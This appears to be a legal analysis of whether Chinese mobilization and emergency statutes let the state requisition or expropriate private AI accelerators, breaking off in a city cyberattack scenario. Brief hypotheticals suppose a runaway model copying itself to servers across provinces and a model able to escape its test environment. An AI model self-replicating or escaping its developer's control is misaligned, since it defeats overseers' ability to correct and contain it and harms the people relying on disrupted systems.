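# China's legal powers to requisition civilian resources, and whether they reach privately held AI accelerators

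## What requisition and expropriation mean in Chinese law, and who holds the power

Chinese law gives the state several powers to use private property temporarily or take it permanently when national defense or a civil emergency requires it. The main statute for defense is the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 (the Mobilization Law), which the legislature revised in August 2026 with effect from 1 October. AI accelerators are the chips, mostly data-center GPUs, that companies use to train and run AI models. Could the central government use these powers to order a private company to hand over its accelerators or move them to a site that officials choose, and what legal steps would it have to follow?

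Some proposals for international agreements on AI would have states gather their accelerators in monitored facilities. A government that signed such an agreement would need the power under its own law to move hardware it doesn't own.

### Borrowing and keeping

Chinese law uses similar words for two different powers. Requisition (征用, *zhengyong*) is compulsory temporary use, in which the owner keeps title and gets the property back. Expropriation (征收, *zhengshou*) is a compulsory transfer of ownership to the state in return for compensation. Suppose a cloud company has 2,000 accelerators in a data center in Guizhou. It would be requisition if the authorities ran defense workloads on them for six months and then returned them, and expropriation if the state paid the company and kept the chips.

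In 2004 the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, added the terms "expropriation" and "requisition" to the Constitution's article on private property. Wang Zhaoguo, who presented the amendment, explained that expropriation changes who owns the property, while requisition changes only who may use it. The same distinction appears in 愛傳媒's *大陸國防動員法16年來首次大修 增加以黨領軍、習近平強軍思想、平戰轉換條文* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the revised Mobilization Law. According to 紫牛新闻's *国防动员人人有责 南京市鼓楼区开展专题解读* (2026), officials in Nanjing's Gulou district similarly told local company managers in November 2026 that the authorities return requisitioned goods promptly after use, after restoring the function of anything they have modified.

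Requisitioned property is meant to be returned, so requisition is a poor fit for a plan to keep chips in a monitored building with no end date. Chips also age quickly, so an accelerator returned after four or five years would be worth much less.

### What kind of rule can authorize a taking

Article 13 of the Constitution, China's highest law, allows the state to expropriate or requisition citizens' private property if the public interest requires it, the state follows the law, and it pays compensation. Because the article refers to "citizens", it may not cover companies. Their constitutional protection comes more from Article 11, which promises in general terms to protect the lawful rights and interests of the private sector. Chinese courts do not strike down statutes for breaching the Constitution, so both articles would be of little use to a company in court and matter mainly as requirements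 for lawmakers.

The Legislation Law governs who may make which kind of rule. Its Article 11, as amended in 2023, allows only a statute to regulate the expropriation and requisition of non-state property. A statute here means an act of the full NPC or of its Standing Committee, the permanent body that passes most Chinese laws. The original law of 2000 reserved expropriation to statute but not requisition, which was added in 2015.

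Article 12 of the same law allows one exception to the reservation. Where no statute yet exists, the NPC or its Standing Committee may authorize the State Council, China's central government, to regulate some reserved matters first. The State Council cannot do so without a formal decision from one of them, which must set the purpose and scope of the authorization and, as a rule, a term of no more than five years.

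So neither a ministry nor a province could create a power to seize chips by issuing a notice. If the industry ministry told every owner of more than 1,000 accelerators to surrender them to a national computing hub, it would need a statute authorizing the order. This requirement protects *non-state* property, so it does much less for the large stocks of accelerators that state-owned telecom carriers hold, and the government can influence those carriers as a shareholder anyway. The requirement also covers only expropriation and requisition, so an order that moves equipment but leaves both title and use with the owner may fall outside it.

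State Council regulations rank below the statutes, and local regulations and rules rank below those. Both levels fill in procedure. Some State Council regulations are issued jointly with the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. For example, 陕西省人民政府's *陕西省民用运力国防动员办法* (2007), Shaanxi province's measures on mobilizing civilian transport, was expressly based on the National Defense Law and a national regulation on the same subject. It put governments at county level and above in charge of organizing and dispatching vehicles, related equipment and crews. It applied in war, in military exercises and in disaster relief involving troops. Computing equipment has no evident equivalent of these transport rules, so officials who wanted accelerators would have to rely on the general wording of the statutes.

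### The statutes

| Statute | Situation it covers | What the state may do |
|---|---|---|
| National Defense Law (revised 2020), Article 51 | Mobilization for national defense | Expropriate or requisition equipment, facilities, vehicles, premises and other property |
| Mobilization Law (2010, revised 2026), Chapter 10 | The period after the state has decided to mobilize | Expropriate or requisition civil resources |
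| National Defense Transportation Law (in force since 2017) | Transport for defense purposes | Requisition civilian vehicles and transport facilities (wording of the 2014 draft) |
| Civil Code (in force since 2021) | Disaster relief, epidemic control and other urgent needs | Requisition movable and immovable property |
| Emergency Response Law (2007, revised 2024) | Natural disasters, accidents, epidemics and public-security incidents | Requisition equipment, premises, vehicles and supplies |
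| Martial Law (1996) | Unrest grave enough for martial law | Temporarily requisition premises, facilities, vehicles and machinery |

The Mobilization Law defines "civil resources" as facilities, equipment, premises and other goods that organizations or individuals own or use for production, services or daily life.

Of the six, only the top two clearly let the state take ownership of movable goods such as chips, and both depend on national defense mobilization. The emergency statutes allow only temporary use, a distinction that matters if the chips are to be relocated permanently.

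Article 51 of the National Defense Law is the broadest of these provisions. In China Daily's English text, *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020), the state may take the "equipment, facilities, means of transportation, premises, and other properties" of organizations and individuals for mobilization, and owes "fair and reasonable" compensation for direct economic losses. An accelerator is equipment on any ordinary reading. But officials probably could not safely act on Article 51 alone, because it authorizes taking property "in accordance with the law", which leaves the conditions and procedure to another statute, in practice the Mobilization Law.

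The 2026 revision added expropriation to the Mobilization Law, but Article 51 of the National Defense Law had allowed both requisition and expropriation since January 2021. Domino Theory's *New law prepares Chinese society for wartime crisis* presents the addition as giving China more power to seize private property, which is accurate if the Mobilization Law is considered alone.

The transportation law bears on accelerators only indirectly. Xinhua's *New law on national defense transport ready for vote* (2016) described a bill covering the planning, construction, management and use of railways, roads, waterways, aviation, pipelines and mail services for defense. Article 7 of the earlier consultation draft, gov.cn's *中华人民共和国国防交通法（征求意见稿）* (2014), would have let the state requisition civilian vehicles, transport facilities and transport supplies, and it left procedure and compensation to other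 laws. A statute of this kind could let the state requisition trucks to relocate servers, but it would not give the state a right to the servers themselves.

None of these provisions mentions AI chips by name. The closest general provisions in the revised Mobilization Law are Article 7, on a data-service system for mobilization, and Article 8, on developing mobilization forces in emerging fields. In *专家解读新修订的国防动员法*, 佟 (2026) interviewed two scholars about the revision for the military press. Xu Kui of the National Defense University listed the emerging fields as including artificial intelligence, the oceans, space, cyberspace and biology. Li Weihai of the China University of Political Science and Law went further, saying that the new provisions extend mobilization from people, goods and money to data support, network protection and the dispatch of computing power.

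Li's remark suggests that at least one prominent Chinese security lawyer already thinks of computing power as something the state can mobilize. But it is weak support for a power to move hardware. Li was commenting on Articles 7 and 8, and neither contains the words "computing power". In Chinese computing policy, "dispatch" (调度) usually means routing jobs between data centers without moving the machines. The better argument that requisition powers reach accelerators is that they are equipment.

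### Whether a separate requisition law exists

No statute called the "Law on National Defense Requisition of Civil Resources" appears to be in force, and no public draft seems to exist, though readers researching this subject may come across the title.

None of the 130 numbered projects in the NPC Standing Committee's legislative plan for the term ending in 2028 is a requisition law, according to a translation by NPC Observer (2023), which tracks the Chinese legislature. The plan places 79 projects in the category closest to readiness and 51 in a less urgent one. The related projects are all in the less urgent category: changes to the Mobilization Law, the National Defense Transportation Law and the Civil Air Defense Law, and new laws on the militia and national reserves. A separate list of areas for study does not mention requisition.

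The plan is not binding. NPC Observer notes that the Standing Committee adjusts its agenda through annual plans, and the document itself allows unlisted bills, including bills on national defense. A separate statute could therefore still appear before 2028, but it looks unlikely for now because the Standing Committee has just rewritten the chapter it would duplicate.

The title is most likely a loose name for that chapter. In the 2010 text of the Mobilization Law (*中华人民共和国国防动员法*), Chapter 10 is headed 民用资源征用与补偿, "Requisition of Civil Resources and Compensation". The revised heading, 民用资源征收、征用与补偿, adds expropriation (征收) before requisition. Without the words about compensation, and with "national defense" at the front, the revised heading nearly matches the name of the supposed law. A memo that cites the supposed law as an independent legal ground should cite Chapter 10 of the Mobilization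 Law instead.

### Who decides and who carries it out

China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026) reports that the revised Mobilization Law has 14 chapters and 82 articles. Chapter 2 sets out the chain of authority, and the promulgated text is in 人民日报's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026). Under Article 13, the NPC Standing Committee decides on general or partial mobilization, and the President then issues the order. Under Article 14, the State Council and the Central Military Commission jointly submit the proposal beforehand and organize the work afterwards. Local governments at every level then carry out the tasks assigned from above in their own areas.

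The National Defense Mobilization Commission, a coordinating body that dates from 1994, sits alongside this chain. Thorne (2024), in *China's National Defense Mobilization System*, testimony to a US congressional commission, describes it as a joint civilian and military body under the premier, with counterparts at each level of government down to the county. Richter and Rosen, in a conference paper also titled *China's National Defense Mobilization System*, list among the mobilization commission's members in 2017 and 2018 the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Finance and the agency that supervises state-owned companies. A relocation of accelerators would involve more or less the same bodies anyway.

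The commission organizes, guides and coordinates, and under Article 17 its member agencies implement what it agrees, each within its own remit. An order to a company would therefore come from a government. Thorne's account of the requisition process before the revision is consistent with this. The military drafts a request and submits it to the government, which coordinates among its specialized offices and issues the requisition order to the owner. The authorities then pay compensation if the owner has suffered damage or other direct economic harm. The army therefore does not normally send its own demand to a data center.

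Thorne collects complaints about the mobilization system from Chinese military media and academic writing, including unclear responsibilities, thin staffing and local officials who neglected mobilization because they cared more about economic growth. One recurring complaint concerned an arrangement called "the military above, the people below" (上军下民), in which civilian mobilization offices in the provinces answered to national offices run by the military. This arrangement was at odds with the Constitution. Reforms from 2022 moved much of the administrative work to civilian offices under the economic planning authorities. To allow this, the Standing Committee had temporarily adjusted parts of the old Mobilization Law in October 2021, as Xu explained to 佟. The 2026 revision made the new division of labor permanent law. The shift may make accelerators easier to mobilize, since the planning authorities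 also steer where China builds its large data centers.

The Communist Party has authority over all of these bodies, and the revised law makes this more explicit than the old one did. Article 9 of the 2010 *中华人民共和国国防动员法* gave the State Council and the Central Military Commission joint leadership of mobilization work nationwide. Article 3 of the revised text places that work under the Party's leadership, and Article 17 places the national commission under the "centralized and unified leadership" of the Party's Central Committee. Local commissions work under the Party committee at their own level, with guidance from the commission above. Richter and Rosen found a similar arrangement already in place in the provinces, where the Party secretary chaired the commission and the governor and the military district commander served as deputies.

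The Party has no separate legal power to requisition anything under these statutes. Even if a Party committee had already decided the matter, a company would get its order from a government office, and the order would still need a statutory ground. How hard that ground is to establish depends on the decision made at the national level. Under the second paragraph of Article 14, if a direct threat demands an immediate response, the State Council and the Central Military Commission may take the necessary measures in the Mobilization Law without waiting for the Standing Committee, while reporting to it at the same time.

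## Whether the conditions for national defense mobilization are met

Officials can requisition chips under Chapter 10 of the Mobilization Law only after the state has decided to mobilize. That decision depends on a finding that the country faces a threat, and the law gives little detail on what counts as one.

### The ordinary route

Article 13 of the revised law, in the text 人民日报 published, lists five things that may come under threat: China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security and "development interests" (发展利益). The list is joined by "and", but requiring a threat to all five at once would make the law almost unusable, so a threat to any one is presumably enough. When there is such a threat, the executive can propose mobilization, the Standing Committee then decides on the proposal, and the president issues the order.

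China could lawfully mobilize without any fighting, because nothing in this sequence requires an attack or a declaration of war. Under the Constitution, when the full NPC is not in session, the Standing Committee may declare a state of war if China suffers an armed attack or must honor a treaty of common defense against aggression. The Constitution also gives the Standing Committee the power to decide on mobilization, but without those conditions.

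The ordinary route can also be quick. According to NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026), the Council of Chairpersons, which sets the Standing Committee's agenda, decided on 18 August 2026 to convene the session that began a week later. The Standing Committee normally meets about every two months but can hold extra sessions.

The law does not define partial mobilization (局部动员). The term usually means mobilization of some regions or sectors, whereas general mobilization covers the whole country. The 2010 text allowed special measures, such as controls on industries and on the movement of goods, only in the area where mobilization was under way. Because local governments only carry out tasks assigned by higher authorities, a province that sees a threat cannot mobilize on its own.

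Whether officials can requisition accelerators could depend heavily on how the Standing Committee words a partial mobilization. If it mobilized only Fujian and two neighboring provinces over a crisis in the Taiwan Strait, a data center in Guizhou would be outside the mobilized area, and officials there would probably have no mobilization task on which to base a requisition. The Standing Committee could avoid this problem by covering large computing facilities nationwide, which Articles 13 and 14 do not seem to rule out.

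Under Article 19, the authorities must lift mobilization measures once the threat has gone, using the same powers and procedure they used to impose them. To end a formal mobilization, they must go back to the Standing Committee. The article sets no maximum term and no periodic review, and it gives owners no right to ask whether the threat still exists. The danger from a widely copied AI model might not have as recognizable an end as a border crisis, so a mobilization against it could stay in force for years.

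### Acting first and reporting at the same time

Article 14 provides a shortcut for when even a week is too long to wait. If a threat to one of the five interests is *direct*, the State Council and the Central Military Commission may take "necessary" measures before the Standing Committee decides.

The State Council and the Central Military Commission must report the measures to the Standing Committee, but they do not need its approval. The law sets no deadline for the Standing Committee to confirm the measures, and they do not lapse if it does not act. The Standing Committee could presumably stop them, because the Constitution lets it supervise both bodies and annul State Council decisions that conflict with a statute, but Article 14 does not provide for this. Article 14 also does not explain how a direct threat differs from an ordinary one.

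It is less clear whether officials could requisition chips under the shortcut. In the 2010 text, the power to requisition began "after the state decides to carry out national defense mobilization", and much of the revised law uses the same phrase. A cautious lawyer might say that only the Standing Committee, and not the two executive bodies, can make that decision, and that until it does, officials can prepare a requisition but not carry one out. That reading may be too narrow for an emergency clause, and Article 14 refers to the measures in the law without excluding any.

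 The word "necessary" still sets some limit. Temporary use of a cluster is easier to defend as an emergency step than permanent expropriation.

### What the revision changed

The Party leadership decided in 2019 to reform the mobilization system, according to the official explanation of the April draft. When the Standing Committee suspended parts of the old law in October 2021, it asked for a permanent amendment once the reforms had matured. The National Development and Reform Commission and the military's mobilization department wrote the first version, which the Ministry of Justice then reworked with them and the military's legal office. The draft revision of the National Defense Mobilization Law had its first reading on 27 April 2026 (Xinhua, *Draft revision to China's National Defense Mobilization Law submitted for first reading*, 2026). It had 80 articles then and 82 when the Standing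 Committee passed it on 28 August.

Bogusz (2026), in *Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL*, counted 12 new articles, 2 deletions, 63 amended articles and only 7 that stayed the same. He judged that most of the changes tidy up or clarify the law. The clauses on the trigger fit that description fairly well:

| Point | Mobilization Law, 2010 | National Defense Law, Article 47 (in force since 2021) | Mobilization Law, revised 2026 |
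|---|---|---|---|
| Interests under threat | Sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security (Art. 8) | The same four, plus development interests | The same five (Art. 13) |
| Who decides and who issues the order | Standing Committee, then President (Art. 8) | Left to the Constitution and other statutes | Unchanged (Art. 13) |
| Acting before a decision | Direct threat to the four interests (Art. 9) | No provision | Direct threat to the five interests (Art. 14) |
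| Definition of mobilization | None | None | Added (Art. 2) |
| Ending mobilization | Same powers and procedure as for starting it (Art. 14) | No provision | Unchanged (Art. 19) |

"Development interests" is the only addition to the list, and it was already in the National Defense Law. When that law's revision took effect in January 2021, Chan reported in the South China Morning Post that the phrase was a ground for mobilization for the first time. Samantha Hoffman, a specialist on Chinese mobilization, also links the 2026 wording to the earlier law, according to Onlinekhabar's *China's new defence law allows mobilisation of civilian resources during war*.

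For the ordinary route, the revision mostly brought one statute into line with another. Between 2021 and 2026, a government that wanted to mobilize over development interests could cite Article 47 but would have had to use a procedure written for the other four interests.

The shortcut did become wider in October 2026. Until then, the two executive bodies could act first only over a direct threat to one of the four older interests, because Article 47 contains no similar shortcut. They can now also do so over a direct threat to development interests alone.

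### Did the threshold fall below war?

The Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, thinks the revision probably widens the range of cases the law covers and may let Beijing invoke it short of war. It cites the wording about a "direct threat" to the five interests.

This evidence does not support the claim well. The "direct threat" wording was already in Article 9 of the 2010 law, and it governs only the shortcut. The ordinary route requires only a threat. As the institute says, China can mobilize without being at war, but the 2010 law already allowed that. *Beijing Is Preparing a Legal Framework for Mobilizing Resources* (Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, 2026) makes a similar mistake when it presents threats to unity and security as new grounds.

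Accounts from before the revision also describe a system with uses outside war. In 2024 Thorne told the US commission that mobilization responds to "war and non-war emergencies". Richter and Wang (2025) write in *China's Transition to a War-Oriented National Defense Mobilization System* that the system's priorities shifted toward economic development and domestic emergency response in the mid to late 2000s, before reforms from 2015 turned it back toward war. A Jamestown Foundation analysis cites a 2018 article in a Chinese military newspaper that listed disaster relief and "stability maintenance" among the system's priorities. All three describe the mobilization apparatus, which can do a lot without a formal order, so they are weaker evidence of which situations legally permit mobilization. There appears to be no public record of the Standing Committee ordering mobilization under the 2010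 law.

OSW's *Amendment to China's National Defence Mobilisation Law* (2026), also by Bogusz, describes the revision as a significant expansion of the state's capacity to mobilize resources quickly, including technological and digital ones, but not a fundamental overhaul. It places the revision within a long-term policy of preparing for a possible conflict with the United States, and finds no grounds for linking it to a specific offensive in the near term. A state can become better at mobilizing while the legal test for doing so stays much the same.

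The official explanation of the draft does not list the trigger among the main changes. It covers general principles, leadership, planning, reserve personnel, stockpiles, public education and penalties. The drafters may have seen the new phrase as a matter of consistency. They may also have preferred not to draw attention to it, so the omission doesn't settle much. (The explanation does not list the chapter on civil resources either, and that chapter gained a power of expropriation.)

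*China strengthens national defense mobilization* (2026), an editorial in the Party-owned Global Times, dismissed criticism about "lowering the threshold for war" and argued, fairly, that having the legal capacity to mobilize is different from deciding to do it. The editorial then compared the law with the US Defense Production Act, which Washington used to obtain ventilators and to deal with a shortage of infant formula. Neither was a war, so the comparison tends to support the view that governments use such laws short of war. The editorial does not say what "development interests" covers.

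The statute does not require an opponent to strike first, a condition that would make the threshold for mobilization much higher. Chinese officials and experts have described such a condition only in public statements. On 24 September 2026 Defense Ministry spokesman Jiang Bin said that mobilization follows the principles of self-defense and of striking only after an opponent has struck, according to the Beijing newspaper 新京报 (2026). Six years earlier, an expert told Global Times (2020) that China would respond with military measures only if an opponent adopted "war-like measures". Leaders can change such a policy without amending the law.

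The institute would have a stronger case if it relied on "development interests" instead of "direct threat". In November 2026, Zhang Cong of the National Defense University answered a soldier's question in the military's newspaper and called the phrase an important extension of the purpose of mobilization. Zhang noted that China's supply chains, energy routes and communication networks now reach far beyond its borders. On that view, a foreign embargo on chips or the closure of a shipping lane could perhaps justify mobilization. Concern about the phrase dates from the earlier statute. In a report carried by Lokmat Times, the commentator Chen Daoyin said the phrase would give China legal grounds to launch a war in the name of its development interests.

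The new phrase adds little in a conflict over Taiwan, the case most foreign commentary focuses on, because "unity" in the 2010 text would already have covered it. For example, Taipei Times' *China revises mobilization law for 'national unification'* (2026) quotes an official who ties the revision to Xi Jinping's aim of unification with Taiwan.

### What companies must do in peacetime

Under Article 10, organizations and citizens must complete preparatory work "in accordance with law" in peacetime, and must carry out the tasks the state sets once it has decided to mobilize. Article 5 of the 2010 law had the same rule.

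Most of the peacetime duties fall on particular groups:

- Organizations that the potential survey covers must supply accurate and timely data (Article 26).
- Organizations that hold strategic reserves must maintain and rotate them (Article 41).
- Organizations with military production or repair tasks must stock the equipment, technology, data and software they need, and hold regular drills (Article 47).

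Onlinekhabar adds that organizations in sectors such as telecommunications and cybersecurity must form and train specialized teams. A telecom carrier with a large GPU cluster might therefore have to train staff years before any mobilization order. None of these duties requires a company to surrender or relocate equipment.

Writing about the April draft in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, Hoffman argued that the law treats even a commercial AI model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 as an asset the state can mobilize, and that it requires continuous integration into the mobilization system. She is right that preparation is continuous, but the stockpiling duty in Article 47 binds only organizations given a military task, and Article 10 creates no general duty to keep accelerators ready for the state. An AI company with no such task would mainly have to answer the survey.

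### Whether a dangerous AI development could be the threat

The conditions are easier to meet when the threat is foreign. If another country's AI system were attacking Chinese power grids, or were about to give that country a decisive military advantage, Beijing could call it a threat to security in the ordinary sense. Pooling private accelerators to build a defense would also fit the new definition in Article 2, which China Daily translates as measures that "convert economic and social strength into national defense capabilities". Zhang counts data and computing power among the new kinds of resources available for mobilization.

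Zhang also describes AI as an important vehicle for China's development interests, which makes it something for the state to protect. The article does not discuss AI accidents or systems that escape human control. It would support mobilization against a foreign attempt to cripple China's AI industry more strongly than mobilization against a danger the industry itself had created.

As an example of the second kind of danger, suppose a Chinese developer loses control of a model, which copies itself to servers in several provinces and begins to disrupt payment systems. The State Council and the Central Military Commission could plausibly call this a direct threat and use the shortcut. Article 13 does not say that a threat must come from abroad, and the National Security Law of 2015 defines national security as including freedom from internal as well as external threats.

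The difficulty is the purpose in Article 2, which is to turn economic strength into defense capability. Gathering chips to switch them off or monitor them removes a danger, but it doesn't obviously serve that purpose. A government lawyer could reply that protecting the threatened networks is defense because the armed forces depend on them too. That argument might work during an attack, but it would be much less convincing as a basis for years of routine monitoring.

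The civil emergency statutes fit an accident better, although they allow only temporary use. Articles 4 and 53 of the revised law require the authorities to connect mobilization with emergency response, including in planning, command and supplies. In practice, the same officials might run both. Each order would still need its own legal basis, and the link between the two systems does not let officials use mobilization powers in an ordinary emergency.

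A danger that scientists expect but that has not yet appeared is an even harder case. If experts warned that the next generation of models might be uncontrollable, the Standing Committee could perhaps treat that possibility as a threat, since threats concern future harm. The shortcut would fit poorly, because the danger would be neither direct nor immediate.

### Who could dispute the finding

The Standing Committee is the only body with a clear legal power to reject a proposal to mobilize. It very rarely votes anything down, and the Party leadership would almost certainly have settled the matter before the proposal arrived. OSW says the revision effectively removes state institutions from the decision, which may be a fair description of the politics. Legally, though, local officials would still have no mobilization power without a Standing Committee decision and a presidential order, or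 a valid use of the shortcut.

An owner has far less room to object. Domino Theory quoted Yang Tai-yuan, who chairs a security association in Taiwan, as calling the law "a blank check" because the authorities could take the property of any company operating in China if they considered it necessary. Yang is mostly right when the question is whether a threat exists. The law sets no standard of proof and does not require the government to publish its evidence, and Chinese courts do not review acts of state such as a decision to mobilize. A company could at most dispute how officials had applied the order to its own equipment.

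## Requisition in civil emergencies under the Civil Code and the Emergency Response Law

A county or city government can requisition private equipment in a civil emergency without a mobilization order or a decision by the Standing Committee. It needs two statutes to do so. The Civil Code contains the general property rules, including what the state owes owners whose property it takes, and the Emergency Response Law specifies which officials may act and when. Under these laws, officials can fairly easily borrow a company's accelerators during a disaster, but they cannot keep them.

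### Land, buildings and movable goods

Four articles of the National People's Congress' *Civil Code of China* (2020) deal with takings. The two most important, Articles 243 and 245, are in the property book.

| Article | Subject | Property | Condition | What the state owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | Expropriation and requisition in general | Immovable and movable | Public interest | Fair and reasonable compensation |
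| 243 | Expropriation | Collectively owned land, houses and other immovables | Public interest | Compensation |
| 245 | Requisition | Immovable and movable | An emergency, such as disaster relief or epidemic control | Return after use, and compensation |
| 327 | Losses of people with use rights over someone else's property | Immovable and movable | The taking ends or impairs the use right | Compensation under Article 243 or 245 |

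Immovable property is land and whatever is fixed to it, such as a data center building. The accelerators inside are movable because technicians can unplug and remove the servers that hold them. Cooling plant and power cabling built into the structure are harder to classify. If a city expropriated the building under Article 243 for a new railway line, the cloud company could keep its servers and move them elsewhere.

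Article 117 does not fill that gap. It creates a duty to pay when officials take property within the authority and procedure "provided by law", but it supplies neither the authority nor the procedure. Because it mentions expropriation and movable property in the same sentence, a government lawyer might argue that the Code itself permits the expropriation of chips, but that reads too much into it. The article does suggest that lawmakers expected some statute to allow the expropriation of movable goods, as the National Defense Law and the revised Mobilization Law do.

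That leaves Article 245, which covers accelerators but allows only temporary use. Its list of emergencies is open-ended. The Property Law of 2007, which the Code replaced, mentioned rescue and disaster relief, and legislators added epidemic control in 2020. A cyberattack on hospitals is not listed, but it is similar enough that the words "such as" probably cover it. However, like Article 117, Article 245 depends on another statute for authority and procedure.

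Article 327 protects people who hold a usufruct, a property right to use and profit from something owned by someone else. A company that builds a data center on state-owned urban land normally holds such a right over the land. A customer who has reserved 500 accelerators for a year almost certainly has no usufruct over them, because Article 116 allows only statute to create types of property right, and renting servers is a matter of contract. If officials requisitioned the cluster, the customer would have to rely on its contract with the cloud company, and the company might well argue that a government order made performance impossible.

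### Who may requisition, and for how long

Article 12 of the Emergency Response Law, which the Standing Committee revised in June 2024 with effect from 1 November that year, provides the authority missing from the Civil Code. Any government at county level or above, or any of its departments, may requisition equipment, facilities, premises, vehicles and other property to meet the urgent needs of an emergency. They must return the property promptly once they have finished using it or the emergency work has ended, and pay fair and reasonable compensation for the requisition and for any damage or loss.

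The 2007 version gave this power to "relevant" governments and mentioned neither urgency nor any particular kind of property. The revision therefore limits the power a little, but it also makes the power easier to apply to servers because the article now names equipment.

"County level or above" includes the State Council, so the central government could use Article 12. It would also have good reason to take charge of a serious AI incident. Article 18 assigns an emergency that crosses administrative boundaries to the government above the affected areas, or jointly to their respective superiors. Article 19 has the State Council direct the response to the most serious emergencies and allows it to set up a national command body. The central government could therefore order the temporary requisition of accelerators in several provinces at once, without mobilizing.

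Article 76 contains a second, narrower requisition power. It lets the government leading the response, and that government's departments, requisition equipment and supplies needed for "emergency rescue" (应急救援). Running software to trace an intruder through a network is not obviously rescue, so a careful official would cite Article 12 first. Article 56 calls for wider use of cloud computing and AI in responding to emergencies, which makes it somewhat easier to treat computing equipment as an ordinary part of a response.

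The statute contains very little procedure. During the Standing Committee's review of the revision, some members, government departments and local authorities asked for detailed steps, compensation standards and return dates. The legislature's Constitution and Law Committee replied, in a report of 27 June 2024, that the bill already covered conditions, compensation and return, and that local authorities could work out the operating rules. Companies in Shenzhen and Guiyang may therefore face different paperwork for the same kind of order. A company could object that the Civil Code requires a procedure "provided by law" and that a city's notice is not law. The wording gives this objection some support, but it would probably fail because the legislature knew about the gap and chose to leave it to local authorities.

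Article 12 as enacted allows only requisition, although some official documents also mention expropriation in connection with emergencies. Tang Yijun, then justice minister, told the Standing Committee in December 2021 that the bill would improve the system for both. The national emergency plan that the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued in February 2025 tells authorities that they may expropriate or requisition property as emergency supplies, "in accordance with law", but a plan is not a statute and cannot create a power to expropriate. The drafters may have been thinking of fuel, medicine and other goods that a response uses up. The plan's section on recovery suggests this, since it requires authorities to return whatever part of the requisitioned property they can. Accelerators could be returned after a month of use, though somewhat worn.

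The Emergency Response Law ties requisition to the length of the emergency but sets no maximum period in days. A government that starts an emergency response must state how long it expects the response to last (Article 72). Once the threat is under control, even if it has not disappeared, the government must declare the response over and stop the emergency measures (Article 86). Mobilization, by contrast, can last until the threat has gone. Officials who fail to return requisitioned property on time, or to pay for it as the rules require, face disciplinary action (Article 95).

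### Whether an AI incident counts as an emergency

Under Article 2 of the Emergency Response Law, an emergency is a sudden event that causes or may cause serious harm to society and that requires emergency measures. It must also belong to one of four classes:

- natural disasters
- accidents
- public health incidents
- public-security incidents, such as terrorism and riots

There is no separate class for AI, so the answer depends on what an AI system does, or what someone does with it.

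Most of the plausible cases would be accidents, the class in which the 2025 emergency plan places incidents involving cybersecurity, network data security and information security. The runaway model that disrupts payment systems does its damage through computer networks, so the authorities could treat it as a cybersecurity incident and therefore as an accident. They could also treat it as a public-security incident, because the plan puts financial emergencies in that class. The choice affects some of the control measures available, but not requisition, since Article 12 applies to all four classes.

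If someone used a model to design a pathogen and an outbreak followed, the outbreak would be a public health incident. The Public Health Emergency Response Law of September 2025 would apply alongside the law on infectious diseases, with the Emergency Response Law filling any gaps. A terrorist attack planned with a model's help would be a public-security incident. Officials would classify both incidents by the harm to people, so they would not need a theory of AI risk to act.

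The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, mentions AI but adds no power to take hardware. The 14-article amendment was the law's first since its enactment in 2016, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, building computing infrastructure, and strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision (translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026).

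The more useful provision is Article 59 of the Cybersecurity Law, which refers the authorities to the Emergency Response Law (CSET translates its title as the "Sudden Public Security Incident Response Law") when a cybersecurity incident leads to an emergency. The wording implies that not every hack is an emergency. A data leak at one games company would normally stay under the Cybersecurity Law. Officials could then require the network operator to fix the problem (Article 57) or summon its managers for an interview (Article 58). With State Council approval, they can also restrict communications in a region (Article 60), but only to protect national security and public order or to respond to a major public-security incident.

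The emergency plan names AI safety once, in a list of risks that authorities should monitor for early signs of trouble, alongside financial anomalies and animal diseases. So the planners think AI could cause an emergency, but have not made it a category of emergency. Another sentence in the plan, which may matter more, directs authorities to raise the response level decisively for extreme events that are improbable, high-risk and out of the ordinary. A model escaping its developer's control would be a good candidate. A higher level brings in more senior officials and more resources, but does not expand the power to requisition.

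The Emergency Response Law gives officials the weakest basis for requisition before any harm has occurred. Suppose a developer finds in testing that its model can break out of a secure environment, although the model is still contained. The potential harm may be serious, but it's doubtful that an emergency has "suddenly occurred". One possible reply is that Article 2 treats prevention as part of emergency response, so officials could use Article 12 before the damage starts if the need is urgent. That seems arguable if escape is hours away, but weak if it is months away.

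The second is the warning system. If an accident is imminent or has become more likely, a local government can issue a warning, and at the two highest warning levels it can assemble rescue equipment and move "important property" (Article 67). This clause deals with evacuating people and saving property from a danger such as a flood, so officials would have to read it very broadly to collect accelerators across a province because they thought the accelerators themselves were the danger.

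Risk that builds up gradually, as companies train larger and larger models, does not fit these emergency powers at all, because it is not sudden and a response to it would have no natural end.

A draft Natural Disasters Prevention and Control Law, released for comment in August 2026, has its own requisition clause. An AI incident cannot be a natural disaster, but a government might still want accelerators during a natural disaster, for example to run flood forecasts. Article 55 lists supplies, vehicles and premises and refers generally to other property, so accelerators would have to come under "supplies" or that general reference. The clause contains no duty to return the goods, although officials who return them late would face discipline under another article.

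The larger difference is in the consequences of refusal. Under the draft, authorities could fine a company 50,000 to 200,000 yuan, or up to 1 million yuan in an especially serious case, and could have the order carried out by force. The Emergency Response Law has no fine specifically for refusing a requisition order. The draft covers only events with natural causes, so these penalties would not apply in a cyberattack even if the legislature passed it unchanged.

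### A city that wants a private cluster for 30 days

Suppose attackers encrypt the records of every large hospital in a city and shut down its buses and metro. The city government wants to use 1,000 of a local cloud company's accelerators for 30 days to run models that search network logs for the intruders. The company refuses to rent them out.

The attack very probably qualifies as an emergency because it is sudden, it does serious harm, and the emergency plan classes cybersecurity incidents as accidents. Accelerators are equipment, so Article 12 covers them.

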